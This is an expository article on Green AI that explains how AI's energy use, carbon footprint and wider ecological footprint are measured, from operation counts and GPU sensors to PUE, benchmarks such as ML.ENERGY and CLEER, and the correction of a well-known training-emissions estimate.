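# Defining Green AI by energy efficiency, carbon footprint or ecological footprint

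## What are the three ways of measuring how green an AI system is?

Green AI is research on the environmental impact of artificial intelligence (AI) and how to reduce it. Researchers measure that impact in three ways. Most look at the energy a computation needs, fewer at the greenhouse gas emissions it causes, and a small number at its wider demands on nature, such as water, land and minerals.

All three ways of measuring how green an AI system is concern the harm it does to the environment, which is a separate subject from the use of AI to help the environment. Clemm and Wimalawarne (2024), in *Towards Green AI*, call the second "green by AI", and a program that reduces a factory's energy use is an example. Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Green AI*, left such studies out of their survey, although the definition of Green AI they propose at the end includes both.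 The benefits are hard to subtract from the harm because they are only potential, while AI already uses electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, but this depends on companies removing the barriers to adoption.

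### Models, data centres and units

Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which a model learns its task from data instead of following steps spelled out by a programmer. Building the model from data is called training, and running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Before the final training run, developers usually experiment by training many trial versions with different settings, known as hyperparameters. Facebook's researchers reported in 2022 that experiments took about 10% of the power their AI used, training 20% and inference 70%. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre cite these figures in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) and add that the shares vary a lot between applications.

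A model is software, so its environmental impact comes from the machines that run it. Large models run on servers in data centres, buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling. Graphics processing units (GPUs) usually do most of the computing. These chips were first designed to render images and can do many calculations at once. Clemm and Wimalawarne trace most of AI's environmental impact to making, installing, running and disposing of this equipment and the networks around it.

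Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is the total amount the device uses over a period, and electricity companies count it in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh equals 3.6 million joules. *Measuring electricity*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration, gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 0.2 kWh in five hours. According to Clemm and Wimalawarne, the most powerful processors draw 500 to 700 watts, so one running at 700 watts for a day uses 16.8 kWh. The usual unit for whole industries is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kWh. The IEA puts the electricity consumption of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, including work other than AI.

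### Where the term came from

The emissions of language models became a research topic in June 2019. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) trained several well-known models for up to a day each and sampled the power that the processors drew. (NLP is natural language processing, the use of computers to handle human language.) They scaled the readings up to the full training times and converted the result into emissions and dollars. Their largest estimate, which other researchers later corrected, got most of the attention. The paper's fairly modest recommendations were that researchers report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings, that universities get fairer access to computing, and that everyone put more work into efficient hardware and algorithms.

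A month later, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave the field its name in *Green AI*. They contrasted Green AI with "Red AI", research that improves accuracy by using huge amounts of computation. They cited an estimate that the computation behind leading models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They checked 60 papers from three major conferences and found that between 75% and 90% of the papers from each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. They considered Red AI valuable but thought there was too much of it compared with work on efficiency.

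To show where the cost comes from, they wrote it as a product:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here R is a research result, E the computation needed to process one example, D the size of the training dataset and H the number of experiments with different settings. Doubling E, D and H makes the result take eight times as much computation. Schwartz and colleagues call the formula a simplification. It leaves out, for instance, how many times the training passes through the data. It still shows why a more efficient model can take more computation to develop than a less efficient one, if its designers ran many more experiments to find it.

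Their 2019 definition of Green AI was strict, covering only research that yields "novel results without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". The 2020 version of the paper defines it more loosely as research "taking into account the computational cost" and encouraging a reduction, as quoted in a table of definitions in *Green AI* (Rojahn and Grum, 2025). A project that uses more computation than its predecessors could not meet the 2019 definition but might well meet the later one.

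"Green" also had a social meaning from the start. Schwartz and colleagues, whose paper founded Green AI, wanted an undergraduate with a laptop to be able to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and expensive computation made that harder. Perhaps for this reason, they recommended counting the arithmetic operations a computer performs instead of using an environmental measure. They called carbon emissions an appealing measure but rejected it because emissions depend on the local electricity supply, so two laboratories cannot compare their results. They also rejected electricity use because it depends on the hardware.

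Rojahn and Grum reviewed 103 studies and found that later authors had broadened the definition to include carbon, then water, then the materials in the hardware. They also list twenty papers that still use the original definition by Schwartz and colleagues without adding any criteria.

### The three levels

Verdecchia and colleagues put this variety in order. For each of the 98 papers in their review they recorded the "level of abstraction" at which the paper quantifies AI's impact, and they distinguished three levels of measurement:

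- Energy efficiency is the useful output a system delivers per unit of energy, such as answers per kilowatt-hour.
- A carbon footprint is the amount of greenhouse gas that an activity causes within a stated boundary.
- An ecological footprint, in the broad sense the review gives the term, takes in everything a system demands of nature, including water, land and minerals.

A single paper can work at more than one level, though most papers in the review used energy efficiency.

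Carbon footprints have their own unit, carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), because greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet. A gas's CO2e is the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect over a set period. The IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, uses 100 years in its glossary entry *carbon dioxide equivalent*. *Annex I* (2022), the glossary of the IPCC, the UN climate panel, describes a carbon footprint as the emissions that an activity causes "directly and indirectly", or that build up over a product's life cycle. That definition covers only CO2, but AI researchers usually report CO2e, which includes methane and other gases, so two figures in "tonnes of carbon" may not be comparable.

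### From computation to wider impacts

The levels follow a chain of cause and effect. Computation uses electricity, and power stations emit greenhouse gases when they generate it. The power stations, the cooling systems and the factories that make the chips also use water, land and minerals. An analyst needs additional information at each step.

Getting from computation to electricity takes knowledge of the hardware. The same calculation uses different amounts of energy on different chips. Strubell and colleagues added up the average power of the main processors, the memory and all the GPUs in use, and multiplied the sum by the running time. Then they multiplied again by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of the data centre, which is its total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. They used 1.58, the global average for 2018. At that value, every kilowatt-hour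 that reaches the computers comes with another 0.58 kWh for cooling and other overheads. (Their formula labels the result "total power", although its unit is the kilowatt-hour. Such slips are common in this literature.)

To convert electricity use into emissions, an analyst has to know where and when the computation ran, because the carbon intensity of electricity (the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour) varies with both. The cloud has "a location and time stamp", as Clemm and Wimalawarne put it. Carbon intensity is low on a grid with plenty of wind, hydro or nuclear power and high on one that burns coal. It also changes through the day, but a data centre runs around the clock and cannot easily delay its work until more wind power is available.

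Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures for two language models of almost the same size that show how much the grid can affect emissions. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours (a megawatt-hour is 1,000 kWh) on a grid that emitted 429 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying the two gives 552 tonnes of CO2e. Training BLOOM took 433 megawatt-hours at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 25 tonnes. GPT-3 used about three times as much energy as BLOOM but caused about 22 times the emissions, mostly because its grid emitted more carbon per kilowatt-hour.

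Measuring wider impacts requires knowledge of the supply chain and of local ecosystems. Data centres use water for cooling, and power stations and chip factories also use it. The harm done by using a litre of water depends on its source, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Taking water from a river in a drought does more harm than taking it from a full one, and drinking water is scarcer than river water. Electricity demand also has local effects, which a global total does not show. Data centres use about 20% of the electricity in Ireland, according to Rottenberg and colleagues, who describe them competing with households and public services there.

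Measuring the electricity an AI system uses misses the emissions from mining raw materials and from making and shipping the servers. Analysts call these embodied emissions, and usually include those from disposal. For information and communication technology as a whole, a 2021 review that Rottenberg and colleagues cite put the embodied share at 30% and the share from use at 70%. Not all carbon footprints include embodied emissions, so two footprints for the same model can differ for that reason alone.

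Carbon footprint is harder to measure than energy use, and ecological footprint is harder still. An engineer with access to the machines can meter their electricity directly. The carbon intensity of a grid is usually available as an average, but often only a chip's manufacturer knows how much water and which minerals went into it. Rottenberg and colleagues complain that companies publish so little that outsiders have to reverse-engineer even the energy used in training. A study of wider impacts therefore covers more of what people care about but relies more on estimates.

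### What to count, and per what

Anyone who calculates a footprint has to decide what to include. The rules for this come from life cycle assessment (LCA), a method that adds up the impacts of a product from raw materials to disposal. The international standard for LCA is ISO 14040. *Environmental Management* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, defines the system boundary as the "set of criteria specifying which unit processes are part of a product system", which determines what the calculation includes.

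In AI, what a measurement includes can change the result by orders of magnitude. Strubell and colleagues found in the logs of one of their own projects that training the model once took 120 hours of GPU time, while all the runs during its development took 239,942 hours, about 2,000 times as much. Both are correct measures of the computation the model needed, depending on whether development is counted.

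Figures in the same table can also cover different things without the table saying so. The table with GPT-3 and BLOOM has one column for emissions before PUE and one for emissions after. For GPT-3, multiplying energy by carbon intensity gives the figure after PUE. For BLOOM, the same multiplication gives the figure before PUE, and adding the data centre's overhead raises it to 30 tonnes. GPT-3's energy figure therefore seems to include cooling already, while BLOOM's does not. Including the overhead for both reduces the gap in emissions from 22 times to about 19. This error is small next to the difference between the grids, but it would be enough to reverse a close comparison. Rottenberg and colleagues warn readers to compare these models with care, since the studies behind them followed no common method.

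The other decision is which functional unit to use, meaning the service to which the analyst assigns the impact. Clemm and Wimalawarne give the example of a car, where the usual unit is one kilometre of travel. The impact of each kilometre includes a share of the impact of the fuel and of the car's manufacture and scrapping. For AI, the unit might be one trained model or one answer to a user. Because many customers share the same servers, the analyst also has to divide the impact of making a server among all the answers it will produce in its lifetime, which means guessing how long it will last and how heavily it will be used.

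The unit has to describe the same service on both sides of a comparison. A correct answer and a wrong one are different services, even if both count as "one answer". Rojahn and Grum therefore want comparisons to fix the task and its target accuracy and speed. They would also count the benefits AI may bring elsewhere only if researchers have quantified them within the same boundary as the environmental harms.

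### Ratios and totals

Energy efficiency is a ratio, while the footprint of a whole service is a total, so a service can become more efficient while its footprint grows. Suppose a chatbot uses 1 watt-hour per answer and gives a million answers a day, using 1,000 kWh. Its developers then halve the energy per answer, and the number of answers triples. The chatbot is now twice as efficient, giving 2,000 answers per kilowatt-hour instead of 1,000, but it uses 1,500 kWh a day, 50% more than before. Halving the energy per answer reduces the total only if the number of answers less than doubles.

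If the lower cost of an answer caused the extra use, economists call this a rebound effect. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone, since the chatbot might have become three times as popular anyway. A footprint can also be expressed as a ratio. For example, grams of CO2e per answer is a carbon footprint with one answer as its functional unit, and it can fall while the service's total emissions rise.

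Something like the chatbot example is happening on a large scale. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50% more. World electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

More users cannot account for all of the rise in electricity use. If energy per task fell tenfold and the tasks themselves stayed the same, a 50% rise would require fifteen times as many tasks, but the big model providers reported only about three times as many users. This calculation is rough because the same data centres also train models, but it suggests that each user now asks for much more. The IEA points to newer uses such as video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents that carry out long tasks on their own,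 which can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply. The tenfold gain applies only to an unchanged task, so it does not reflect this shift in what people use AI for.

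## How is the energy efficiency of AI measured?

To measure energy efficiency, researchers need an energy figure and a unit of output. They get the energy figure by counting arithmetic operations, multiplying a chip's power rating by the running time, reading the sensors on the chip, or putting a meter on the power cable. Each successive method gives a figure closer to the electricity the machine actually draws, but requires more access to the machine.

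### Counting operations

An operation count is the number of additions and multiplications a computation needs. These are called floating-point operations (FLOPs or FPOs). For a language model, a researcher can work out the count on paper. The model has billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training, and produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 billion operations per token. Schwartz and colleagues preferred this count to measuring electricity use because it is the same on any computer.

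Energy use does not follow the operation count closely, because chips also use energy to move data. A GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units often wait for them. While they wait, the GPU still draws static power, which doesn't depend on activity. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU that keeps only 60% of its computing units busy but draws static power for the whole running time, so much of that energy is wasted.

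Measurements of 46 models on two generations of Nvidia GPU, the H100 and the newer B200, show that energy use can differ widely from what the number of operations suggests. In the Qwen 3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, one model has 32 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Another has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time, a design known as mixture of experts. It needs about a tenth of the operations of the first, but its energy per token was only 3.56 times lower. A third has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time. By operation count it should need about 30% less energy than the 32-billion model, but it needed more, because its parameters fill the memory of several GPUs.

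Many developers store parameters in 8 bits instead of 16. This reduces the energy each operation needs and leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but the model can still use more energy overall. When the GPUs handled only 8 to 16 requests at once, the 8-bit versions used 13% to 56% more energy in all seven comparisons that Chung and colleagues made, partly because converting the numbers takes extra work. With 65 to 256 requests at once, the 8-bit versions used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. An operation count is useful for comparing algorithms before anyone has built or run them, but it is a poor guide to how much energy they will use.

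### Power ratings

The easiest way to estimate energy is to multiply the chip's power rating by the hours it ran. Manufacturers publish this rating as thermal design power (TDP), which is roughly the heat that the cooling system must remove when the chip is under heavy load. The ML Emissions Calculator, a widely cited online tool from 2019, uses this method and needs only the hardware and running time from the user.

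Chips rarely draw their rated power all the time. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates based on GPU ratings with measured GPU energy for 40 types of model and found that the estimates were nearly always too high. The worst estimate, for a small coding model on an H100, was 4.1 times the measured figure. A rating also covers only one chip, so an estimate based on it can be too low for the whole machine.

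### Sensors on the chip

Modern processors monitor their own power, and software can read the results. On Intel's central processors (CPUs), software reads them through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). When Intel introduced RAPL in 2011, it used a software model to infer power from the chip's activity. Later chips measure power in their voltage regulators, according to *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025).

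RAPL reports the energy use of the processor and, on many machines, the memory, but it can't separate one program's use from another's. *Joule-Profiler* (2026) therefore treats its readings as an upper bound on the processor energy a program uses, and recommends subtracting the energy of the idle machine and running as little else as possible. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between RAPL and the power that machines with Intel processors draw from the supply. A high correlation doesn't show that the readings are accurate, since a sensor that always showed half the true power would correlate perfectly.

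For Nvidia's GPUs, the equivalent of RAPL is the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), and the nvidia-smi program displays its readings. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) compared nvidia-smi's readings on more than 70 GPUs with those of an external meter wired between the power supply and the card. According to Nvidia's documentation, the readings are accurate to within 5 watts, but the researchers found an error of up to 5%, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU.

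They also found that the sensors of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, sampled power during only 25% of the running time. Readings for one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor sampled. Better procedures, which the researchers released as free software, reduced the error in measured energy by 35% on average. The gaps matter a lot for short programs, though probably little for a steady job that runs for hours. Nvidia's sensors also provide only about ten new values a second. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), researchers have had to extend the running time of short programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings.

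Most AI researchers leave the reading to a tool such as CodeCarbon, a free library for the programming language Python. It takes the power of the CPU and GPU at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval, and adds up the results:

Energy = Σ Power(t) · Δt

*Green AI: Systematic Review and Guidelines for Sustainability in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 75 studies, of which only 29 named a measurement tool. The review counted 27 different tools, and CodeCarbon was the most common. Since the tools include different components, two studies that both report "energy consumption" may be measuring different things.

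Leaving out a component can noticeably understate energy use. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) measured the power used to run Google's gemma-3-12b model on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. While the model processed an image, the GPU drew 29.7 watts and the CPU 8.1 watts. Measuring only the GPU would have missed about a fifth of their combined power. On an ordinary computer, the chip sensors also don't measure the power used by the fans or lost in the power supply.

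### A meter at the wall

A meter between the plug and the socket measures all the electricity a computer draws. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used one to check the easier methods. It was a household energy meter, of a type that can cost less than €10, and a camera photographed its display at the start and end of each run. The computer was a workstation with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for fifteen minutes each, repeated everything three times, and compared the meter readings with two estimates for the same runs.

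Multiplying the GPU's power rating by hours of use gave energy estimates that were off by up to 40% in either direction. The estimates were too high for small models, which didn't keep the GPU busy, and too low for large ones. They assumed a constant 300 watts, the figure from the ML Emissions Calculator, whereas the machine drew 534 watts with the most demanding model. Nvidia rates the GPU at 450 watts, so the size and even the direction of the error depend on which figure the user enters.

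CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models better, but its estimates were consistently 20% to 30% too low. Fischer concludes that published figures based on CodeCarbon are underestimates.

When the image classifiers ran on the CPU alone, both methods' errors were more than ten times as large as on the GPU for nearly every classifier. Fischer gives these errors in watt-seconds, not as percentages, and a CPU takes longer to process the same images, so part of the increase probably reflects higher total energy use.

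The experiments covered one workstation, and the tools' errors differ on other machines. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared four tools' estimates with meter readings on three machines. CodeCarbon reported between 80% and 102% of the metered energy, and CarbonTracker, a similar tool, reported between 64% and 85%. Eco2AI and Experiment Impact Tracker reported as little as 50% and 13%, respectively, but they try to isolate the energy of a single program, so comparing them with a meter on the whole machine is not a fair test.

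A correction that adds a quarter or a third to CodeCarbon's estimates for a workstation with one GPU may not suit a server with eight. Rojahn and Grum recommend calibrating estimates against direct measurements, which a laboratory can do on its own machines.

A wall meter can't divide its reading among several users of the same machine, and customers who rent computers in the cloud can't install one. Data centre operators can measure power for whole servers or at the units that distribute electricity within a rack. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a set of tests for language models, offers GPU, whole-server or rack readings, depending on how much access the user has.

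### From the server to the building

Server meters don't measure the energy a data centre uses for cooling or loses in supplying power. Analysts include this overhead by multiplying the server energy by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE). For example, if a hypothetical job uses 1,000 kWh at the servers and the data centre has a PUE of 1.2, the building uses 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 kWh for the job, of which 200 kWh is overhead.

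The result is only as accurate as the server figure. Suppose the 1,000 kWh came from CodeCarbon instead of a meter and was 20% to 30% too low, as on Fischer's workstation. The servers would then have used between 1,250 and 1,430 kWh, and the building between 1,500 and 1,710 kWh. The measurement error at the servers would be larger than the entire overhead that PUE adds.

Many studies leave out the energy that data centres use for cooling and other overhead. Only 7 of the 75 papers reviewed in *Green AI: Systematic Review and Guidelines for Sustainability in Artificial Intelligence* took into account power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its IT equipment. The review gives an average PUE of 1.56. At a data centre with that PUE, a study that measures only the IT equipment omits 36% of the total energy use.

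PUE measures how much energy the building adds, not how efficiently the servers use their share. The electricity used by an idle server and its internal fans counts as computing energy. PUE can also get worse when total energy use falls. Suppose site A installs better chips that need 500 kWh instead of 1,000 for the same job. Some of the cooling has to run regardless, so the overhead falls only from 200 to 150 kWh. The building now uses 650 kWh instead of 1,200, but its PUE has risen from 1.2 to 1.3. PUE also doesn't depend on how clean the electricity is, so a site that runs on coal can have an excellent PUE.

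### Per token, per answer or per correct answer

The common ratios for language models are joules per token and watt-hours per answer. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules. The model on the Jetson used 943 joules for a 256-token answer, which is 3.7 joules per token or 0.262 watt-hours per answer. A 50 watt-hour battery could power at most 191 such answers.

A simple product connects the two ratios:

energy per answer = energy per token × tokens per answer

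Researchers disagree about whether to report energy per token or energy per answer. *Position* (2026) argues that joules per token should become a standard measure alongside accuracy and speed, and that papers should also disclose PUE and how heavily the hardware was used. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark from the University of Michigan, mainly uses energy per answer, because a partial answer isn't useful and some models give longer answers than others. In its 2025 tests, Mistral Large's answers were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B, a model from the same company, and joules per token doesn't reflect that difference. The per-token figure suits an engineer tuning one model on one server, but energy per answer is more informative for choosing between models.

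Unlike those two ratios, accuracy per kilowatt-hour depends on whether the answers are right, but it can favor bad models. In another invented example, one model answers 60% of a test correctly using 1 kWh and another answers 90% correctly using 2 kWh. The first scores 60 points per kilowatt-hour and the second 45, although many users would gladly pay for the extra electricity. A program that guessed at random would score higher than both because it would use almost no energy. Fixing the target accuracy first, as Rojahn and Grum want, avoids this problem.

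### Batch size, answer length and reasoning

The energy efficiency of the same model on the same chip can vary widely depending on how its operator runs it. A server usually works on many requests at once, and the number of requests is the batch size. The GPU can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it for every request in the batch, and the static power is spread over more answers. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could reduce energy per token by a factor of three to five. The number of operations per token stays the same, but each user waits longer.

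Memory limits the batch size because the GPU has to store working data for every answer in progress. This limit can change which of two models uses less energy. In the 2025 tests by Chung and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) needed three times as much memory for this data as Phi-3 Small (7 billion), and the larger model used less energy in large batches.

Long answers need more memory as well as more tokens, so they cost extra in two ways. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps consist of tokens like any others. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 can work with or without reasoning. Chung and colleagues tested it on one B200 GPU, with ordinary conversation in one test and graduate-level science questions in the other:

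| | Conversation, reasoning off | Science questions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Average length of answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at largest batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J (0.026 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) |
| Answers per kilowatt-hour | about 38,000 | about 1,600 |

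The answers with reasoning were 11 times as long and used 2.1 times as much energy per token, so each answer used 23 times as much energy. The average across all the models was similar, at 25 times. The questions were also harder, so reasoning alone may not account for the whole difference.

Answers to the same prompts make a cleaner comparison. The AI Energy Score project gave models 1,000 written prompts, and those that reasoned used 30 times as much energy on average as those that couldn't or had the feature switched off, as Fortune (2025) reported. (An earlier version of the story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), put the figure at 100 times.)

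Generating output other than text can take far more energy. In the 2026 measurements, generating one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, or 7 to 322 watt-hours, depending on the model, the resolution and the number of frames. The most energy-intensive video used as much energy as about 530 of Qwen's reasoned answers.

### Two benchmarks compared

ML.ENERGY and AI Energy Score both test open models, whose published parameters allow anyone to run them. Both count only GPU energy. Chung and colleagues justify this on the grounds that GPUs account for 50% to 70% of the power in a data centre and that GPU readings are easy to repeat elsewhere. Both sets of figures are therefore well below what the whole data centre would use.

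Benchmarks differ in how busy they keep the GPU. ML.ENERGY simulates a popular online service by sending the server a long queue of requests and measuring energy use while the batch is full. It divides that energy by the number of tokens produced in the same period, then multiplies by the average answer length to get the energy per answer. The 2026 study covers seven tasks and 1,858 combinations of model, hardware and settings. At equal response times, the B200 GPU used less energy than the older H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models, with a median saving of 35%.

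AI Energy Score works much like an appliance label, giving each model stars according to the GPU energy it needs for 1,000 queries. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched the ratings in February 2025 to give users "a clear and standardized benchmark". In one class of models on the leaderboard, Qwen3-0.6B used 547 watt-hours and SmolLM3-3B used 12,791, about 23 times as much.

Chung and colleagues object that AI Energy Score processes one request at a time, which leaves the GPU underused and makes the numbers unrepresentative of real services. This objection seems right for absolute figures. SmolLM3-3B used 12.8 watt-hours per query in AI Energy Score, 21 times as much as the reasoning version of Qwen 3 in the table, even though Qwen 3 has about ten times as many parameters. The benchmarks also use different prompts, so batch size may not be the only reason for the gap, but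 their figures clearly should not be compared with each other. Processing one request at a time is realistic for a person running a model on their own computer. The ranking of models could still change in larger batches, as it did with the two Phi-3 models.

### Estimating closed models

The most popular models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are closed. They run only on servers that their developers control, so outsiders can't attach a meter or read the sensors. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had become less open about environmental impact as models grew. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (September 2026) reported that no AI company had published figures comparing the energy use of its models.

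Outsiders can measure how fast an AI service produces tokens, and the energy per token is the power the service draws divided by that speed. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of online AI services, estimates energy mainly from the power rating of the likely hardware, its utilization, the PUE and the measured speed. Where an input is uncertain, it uses a value that gives a higher energy estimate. Every input except the speed is an assumption, and estimates of this kind can differ widely. An often-repeated estimate put a ChatGPT query at 3 watt-hours. Epoch AI, a research institute, redid the calculation for GPT-4o with newer information and got about 0.3 watt-hours. That is close to the 0.24 watt-hours that Google gives for its median Gemini text prompt, as Adolf (2026) notes in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*.

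The most ambitious attempt so far is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released on September 29, 2026. The company's founders are Sasha Luccioni, who led AI Energy Score at Hugging Face, and Boris Gamazaychikov, who worked on it at Salesforce.

CLEER starts with measurements of more than 20 open models, ranging from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The researchers varied the hardware and batch size across more than 2,400 test runs, so the criticism of AI Energy Score doesn't apply here. They then match each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, judging mainly by speed, according to Saporiti (2026) in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*. They use the measured power of those open models to estimate a range for the closed model's energy per token.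 Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* applies these figures to typical chats and to sessions with agents, and adds the energy used by the rest of the server, idle capacity and the building, with a default PUE of 1.45.

The estimated energy use for the same task can vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. The developers' most capable models used nearly four times as much energy on average as their lightweight ones. A typical session with an agent used 27 times as much as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy session used over 100 times as much. Price was an unreliable guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one in five comparisons.

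Sustainable AI Group also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. The IEA, by contrast, says that energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Both could be true, because a new small model may do what only a large one could do a year earlier, while the newest large models may use as much energy per token as their predecessors did.

CLEER has several weaknesses. Speed is only an indirect measure of energy use: a company can make a model faster by using smaller batches or more chips, which often raises energy per token, or by making the model smaller, which usually lowers it. The dashboard assigns every model the same number of tokens, so a model that writes longer answers looks more efficient than it is. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, and outsiders have no tool for measuring their energy use, so the Gemini estimates start from Google's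 published figure and assumptions about how it sets up the hardware. Saporiti noted in October that the charts also lacked the newest models, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon.

The hardest problem is checking the results. The researchers calibrated CLEER against the few figures that companies have disclosed, so agreement with those figures is weak evidence that it works for other models. A fivefold difference between the estimates for two models is probably real, but a 20% difference may not be. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap he hoped that providers who think the estimates are wrong would prove it with data. If a company publishes trustworthy measurements for a model, they can replace CLEER's estimate.

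## How is electricity use turned into a carbon footprint?

The IPCC's definition of a carbon footprint goes back to *A Definition of 'Carbon Footprint'*, a 2008 book chapter in which Wiedmann and Minx tried to settle what the term meant. Companies and campaigners already used the term widely but disagreed about whether it covered only the fuel someone burns or the whole supply chain. Wiedmann and Minx included both direct and indirect emissions. They measured the footprint in tonnes of CO2 and decided against converting it into an area of land, because the conversion would add assumptions and errors.

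Nearly all of AI's carbon footprint is indirect and comes from the power stations that supply its servers and the factories that made them. Clemm and Wimalawarne treat carbon footprinting as a life cycle assessment with only one category of impact.

### The formula

Carbon footprint = server energy × PUE × carbon intensity + share of embodied emissions

The hypothetical job in the previous section used 1,000 kWh at the servers, or 1,200 kWh with the data centre's overhead. On a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that electricity causes 1,200 × 400 = 480,000 grams, or 480 kg, of emissions. On a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same job on the same chips causes 60 kg.

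Published footprints of AI models usually count only the emissions from electricity. Calculating even these takes data that outsiders often lack. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) calculated the 552 tonnes for GPT-3 that later papers repeat. OpenAI told them how much power its GPUs drew and gave them a PUE of 1.10, which their figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours already includes. They had no carbon intensity for the Microsoft data centre that trained the model, so they used the American average of 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. The true footprint could therefore be well below or above 552 tonnes.

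### An estimate that was 88 times too high

The best-known carbon footprint estimate in AI research was wrong because its energy figure was wrong. Strubell and colleagues wanted to include neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best. Researchers at Google had used such a search to improve the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and called the result the Evolved Transformer. Their paper reported that the search took 979 million training steps, but not how much energy it used.

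Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's running time from the published training speed of a large Transformer on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, a 2016 model. At that speed the search would take 274,120 hours. The machine drew about 1,515 watts, so with a PUE of 1.58 the search would use 656,347 kWh. At the American average of 0.954 pounds (433 grams) of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that came to 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. A car emits about a fifth of that over its lifetime, including fuel.

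One of the authors tweeted the table with the "five cars" comparison, and MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked it up. Many readers took it for the footprint of training any AI model, although the same paper put the footprint of one training run as low as 26 pounds. Luccioni, Strubell and colleagues reported in 2025 that 9% of the 100 news articles they examined about ChatGPT's energy use still repeated the claim.

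In 2021, Patterson and colleagues, a group that included the people who had run the search, recalculated its emissions from internal records. They made two corrections:

- The search had tested its candidates on a small stand-in task. It used a smaller model, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step, and one eighth as much data per step. Together these reduced the estimate 18.7-fold, from 284 tonnes to 15.2.
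- The search had run on Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the P100. The data centre's PUE was 1.10, not 1.58. These differences reduced the estimate to 3.2 tonnes.

The local grid made almost no difference to the carbon footprint, because the data centre was in Georgia, where generating electricity emitted 431 grams per kilowatt-hour, about the same as the American average.

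Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the search would take 32,623 hours on a single TPU, close to the 32,633 hours in Google's records. They gave no emissions for the TPU because there was no public information on how much power it drew. Their method would have given about 4.6 tonnes, close to the correct figure, if they had known the 208 watts that Patterson and colleagues later published.

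Patterson and most of his co-authors worked for Google, and outsiders can't check the company's power readings. But the larger of the two corrections doesn't depend on those readings, because the original search paper describes the small stand-in task. Patterson and colleagues admit that its details were scattered over several sections and easy to miss.

They also object to treating the search as part of every training run, because it happened once and anyone can reuse the design it found. Training the Evolved Transformer on TPUs at Google's Iowa site would emit about 2.4 kg. They estimate that using the design in Meena, a later Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search produced.

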